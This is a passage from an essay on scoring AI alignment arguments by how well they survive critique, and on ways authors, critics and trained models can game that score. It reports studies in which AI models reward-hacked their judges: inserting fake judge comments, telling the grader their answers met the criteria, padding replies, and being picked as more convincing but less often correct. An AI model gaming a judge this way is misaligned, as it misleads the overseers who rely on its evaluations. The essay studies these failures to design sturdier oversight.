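Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but not the bias. *Reward hacking* happens when training raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$. A survival score has the same weakness, and its $B$ also includes whatever the critics have no time to check.

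### Claiming less

Suppose an author claims that rewarding a model within short tasks never makes it deceptive. The author could weaken this to the claim that such training doesn't always make a model deceptive. One honest model trained this way would make the weaker claim true, so no critic could refute it, but it would give a developer no reason to trust the training.

Before the round, the scorer can have the author write down the conclusion and name something that would contradict it. If the author later narrows the claim, it counts as a new argument. This stops authors from weakening their claims in response to critique, though they can still start with a weak claim. Setting everyone the same question prevents this too, and suits comparisons between AI-assisted and human work. It suits open-ended research less well, because choosing the question is a large part of the work.

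Hedging can make a claim harder to refute while it still sounds important. "Training may well favor honest reporters, at least in typical cases" survives the objection about the mixed reporter, because the author can answer that such a reporter isn't typical. If the author had to state a probability, such as 80%, a critic could argue that the evidence supports only 40%.

Whether hedging helps an argument survive depends on what the adjudicator has to decide. Hedging was associated with failure when Henselmans and colleagues had nine models defend their verdicts on moral dilemmas. The defences with the weakest grounds typically used words like "might" and "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the rest. About 27% of them contained a phrase such as "I think" or "unclear", compared with 19% of the rest. The weakest and strongest defences were similar in length, with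 medians of 738 and 767 words.

Those judges asked whether a defence gave enough reason to accept the verdict, and a heavily hedged answer seldom does. A critic in a survival round, by contrast, has to show that an argument fails, and hedging leaves less to attack. The adjudicator should therefore also rule on whether the author has supported the conclusion. The study found only a correlation, so the judges may have been reacting partly to the hedged style.

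### Honest revision or evasion

Sometimes an author should respond to a good objection by claiming less. After hearing about the mixed reporter, the builder might honestly limit the claim to predictors that represent the world in only one way. But if nobody can tell which predictors those are, the same wording could let the builder escape the objection without making a testable claim.

Henselmans and colleagues found that models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of defences. Much more often, the models qualified a claim after a question about it, usually without retracting it. The judges could record that a claim had become narrower, but their instructions didn't cover whether the narrowing was justified. The researchers consider that a normative question, which the structure of an argument can't settle. They also searched the defences for phrases such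 as "you're right" and "on reflection". About 97% contained none, and the rest were too few to show whether conceding was a good or bad sign.

Some experiments rule out honest revision. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters not to concede, so those debates can't show an advocate changing its mind for a good reason.

A critique round could let authors revise a claim whenever they like, but record the original as defeated and send the revision to new critics. The scorer then wouldn't need to know why an author had revised. An honest author would get credit for the revised claim if it survived, while an evasive one would have to tell the new critics which predictors the claim covers.

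### Undefined terms

An author might claim that a reporter will be honest "in every case that matters". If a critic describes a case in which it lies, the author can then reply that that case doesn't matter.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, watched people use similar tricks in debates about physics. One debater asked whether melting ice would still leave the water level unchanged if the ice varied in density. The dishonest opponent pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a new question instead. These free-form debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

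Marro and colleagues' rule that obscurity counts as a defeat would help against vague arguments, provided that the critic has to show how the ambiguity affects the argument. For example, the critic could point out that a claim that something "matters" is trivial if the word means "occurs in training" and false if it means "could cause harm". An adjudicator can check both readings. Without this requirement, critics could defeat almost any argument by asking for more definitions.

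A scorer could also rate clarity before the round and return any argument that is too vague. On the scale Cooper and colleagues use for critiques, 0.5 means a reader can see the general direction but the text is significantly ambiguous. If some ambiguity remains, the scorer should reverse Cooper and colleagues' rule on ambiguous positions and favor the plausible reading that is worst for the author.

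### Length and small concessions

Suppose an argument depends on one doubtful premise, and the author surrounds it with 19 well-supported ones. A critic who has time to check five premises and picks them at random has a 25% chance of checking the doubtful one. A good critic will do better, but will still have less time for the doubtful premise than in a four-line argument.

Scoring dead weight wouldn't prevent this, because Cooper and colleagues specifically exclude wordiness from it. All 20 premises would pass.

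Word limits are more effective, but they can encourage vagueness. Barnes and colleagues limited each argument to 250 characters and found that people then struggled to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts, which helped dishonest debaters shift their meaning. An AI author may also find new ways to exploit the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model padded its replies to get better scores from an AI judge. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the model found other ways to raise its scores.

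I would let authors write at any reasonable length but make them list the premises the conclusion needs, up to perhaps five. The argument would fail if critics refuted a listed premise or showed that the author had left out a necessary one. An argument that needs 20 premises would have to go through the round in parts.

An author can also concede small points to protect a doubtful premise. Suppose a critic corrects five minor errors and also objects that nobody has shown that translating the predictor's conclusions is simpler than simulating a viewer. The author thanks the critic, fixes the five errors and claims that the argument is now stronger. A hurried adjudicator may be impressed by how reasonable the author seems and not notice that the last objection went unanswered.

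Barnes and colleagues had a rule that would prevent this. Debaters had to concede or challenge each objection. Conceded objections became part of their own argument. The next round covered only one of the challenged objections, and the whole debate depended on the result. In a critique round, the critic should choose that objection. Elasky and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding critics for stating which premise would change the verdict. They found that many failed verdicts came from accepting the author's breakdown of the problem, which is also how the five small concessions work.

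### Critics who play to win

Critics can exploit the rules too, for instance by flooding an argument with weak critiques. With the 5% error rate from the earlier example, forty worthless critiques would defeat a sound argument 87% of the time, and answering them would also use up the author's time.

Multiplying strength by centrality doesn't discourage flooding a critique with bad points. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, a critique with one good point and nine bad ones usually gets the same product as the good point alone. The bad points lower only other scores, such as correctness. The rubric does discourage the laziest flooding, since merely calling a claim unjustified earns little.

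Telling critics to be fair probably won't work if the reward favors winning. Kenton and colleagues instructed some of their AI critics to confirm correct solutions. The critics often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because they received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. They also quibbled about the wording of the mathematics problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

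A penalty for rejected critiques would discourage critics from flooding the adjudicator with weak ones. Suppose critics gain 1 point when the adjudicator upholds a critique and lose 0.25 when the adjudicator rejects it. Submitting a critique then gains points on average only if it has more than a 20% chance of success. But critics would also hold back an unusual objection with a 15% chance, which might be the one everybody else has missed. Allowing each critic three critiques, with no penalty, would limit flooding and still let critics submit an objection that is unlikely to succeed.

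### Training a model on the score

A model in training could try these tactics thousands of times and keep whatever works. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that this will be a major challenge for anyone who trains a model against its judge. The paper leaves that experiment for future work, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published one on conceptual arguments.

When Kenton and colleagues trained a model in mathematics using only an AI judge's verdicts as the reward, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge. It did this about 90% of the time 30% of the way through training, and almost always by the 60% mark. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

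Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and prevented the collapse in accuracy. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. For alignment arguments, preventing the collapse would be more useful than raising the peak, because nobody would have an answer key for deciding when to stop training.

Models trained on written grading criteria have learned to praise their own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers included claims to the judge that they were correct or met the criteria. The researchers regraded the answers containing such claims, telling the judge to give the claims no credit and to quote supporting text. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though stricter grading in general may explain some of the drop. An author might inflate a survival score in the same way,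 by declaring that a reply "fully resolves" an objection.

An author can get a similar effect without any training by writing many versions and submitting the one the judge likes best. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). An AI wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and the researchers calculated what would happen if a weaker model acting as judge picked its favorite from up to 20 of them. On programming problems, when the judge had more solutions to choose from, its picks were more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, although training-like pressure on the critic brought no clear further benefit. On visual puzzles, picking the judge's favorite improved accuracy even without a critic. The main results cover only 28 questions, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

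The closest evidence on prose comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which reports that automatic rewriting raised papers' scores from AI reviewers without improving the science. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper.

Anyone who trains a model on survival should keep some critics and adjudicators out of the training. If survival rises from 60% to 90% against the training critics but only to 62% against the others, most of the improvement is probably gaming. This check can catch some gaming, since the dialogue model's tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that the researchers had not used for training. But it will miss any trick that fools both sets of critics, and by Bowkis and colleagues' argument, those are the errors most likely to remain.

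### Important arguments that fail

Survival would be an incomplete measure of research even if nobody gamed it. Suppose one researcher submits ten safe claims and all survive, while another submits ten bold proposals and only two survive. They score 100% and 20%, but the second may have contributed much more. Either surviving proposal could change how developers train models, and the failures could save others from trying the same ideas. ARC gave prizes to some ideas about reporters even though it knew how to defeat those ideas.

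Popper thought that a claim's content and its risk of refutation go together. A claim says more if it rules out more, and each thing it rules out is another way for it to be wrong. "It will rain tomorrow" can fail, whereas "it will rain or not rain tomorrow" can't, but tells us nothing about the weather. In terms of probability, adding a claim $B$ to a claim $A$ can never make the whole more likely:

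$$
P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)
$$

Popper valued bold theories that had survived serious tests and gave little credit to theories that were never at much risk of refutation, but both count equally in a plain survival rate.

Before the round, people who know the field could rate an argument's importance separately from its survival, by assuming that the conclusion is correct and rating how much it should change what developers do. This resembles centrality, which measures how much an attack would matter if it succeeded. Raters may disagree a lot about importance, so several should rate each argument. Authors will be tempted to exaggerate importance, so critics should be able to attack their claims about it as part of the argument.

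The scorer should report importance and survival separately instead of multiplying them. On a ten-point scale, a proposal with an importance of 10 and a 20% chance of surviving has the same product as a claim with an importance of 2 that is certain to survive, but a laboratory might want to fund the first and rely on the second. For arguments that fail, the scorer could also record whether critics needed a new idea to defeat them. Requiring a new idea to defeat was one way a proposal could qualify for ARC's $50,000 prize.
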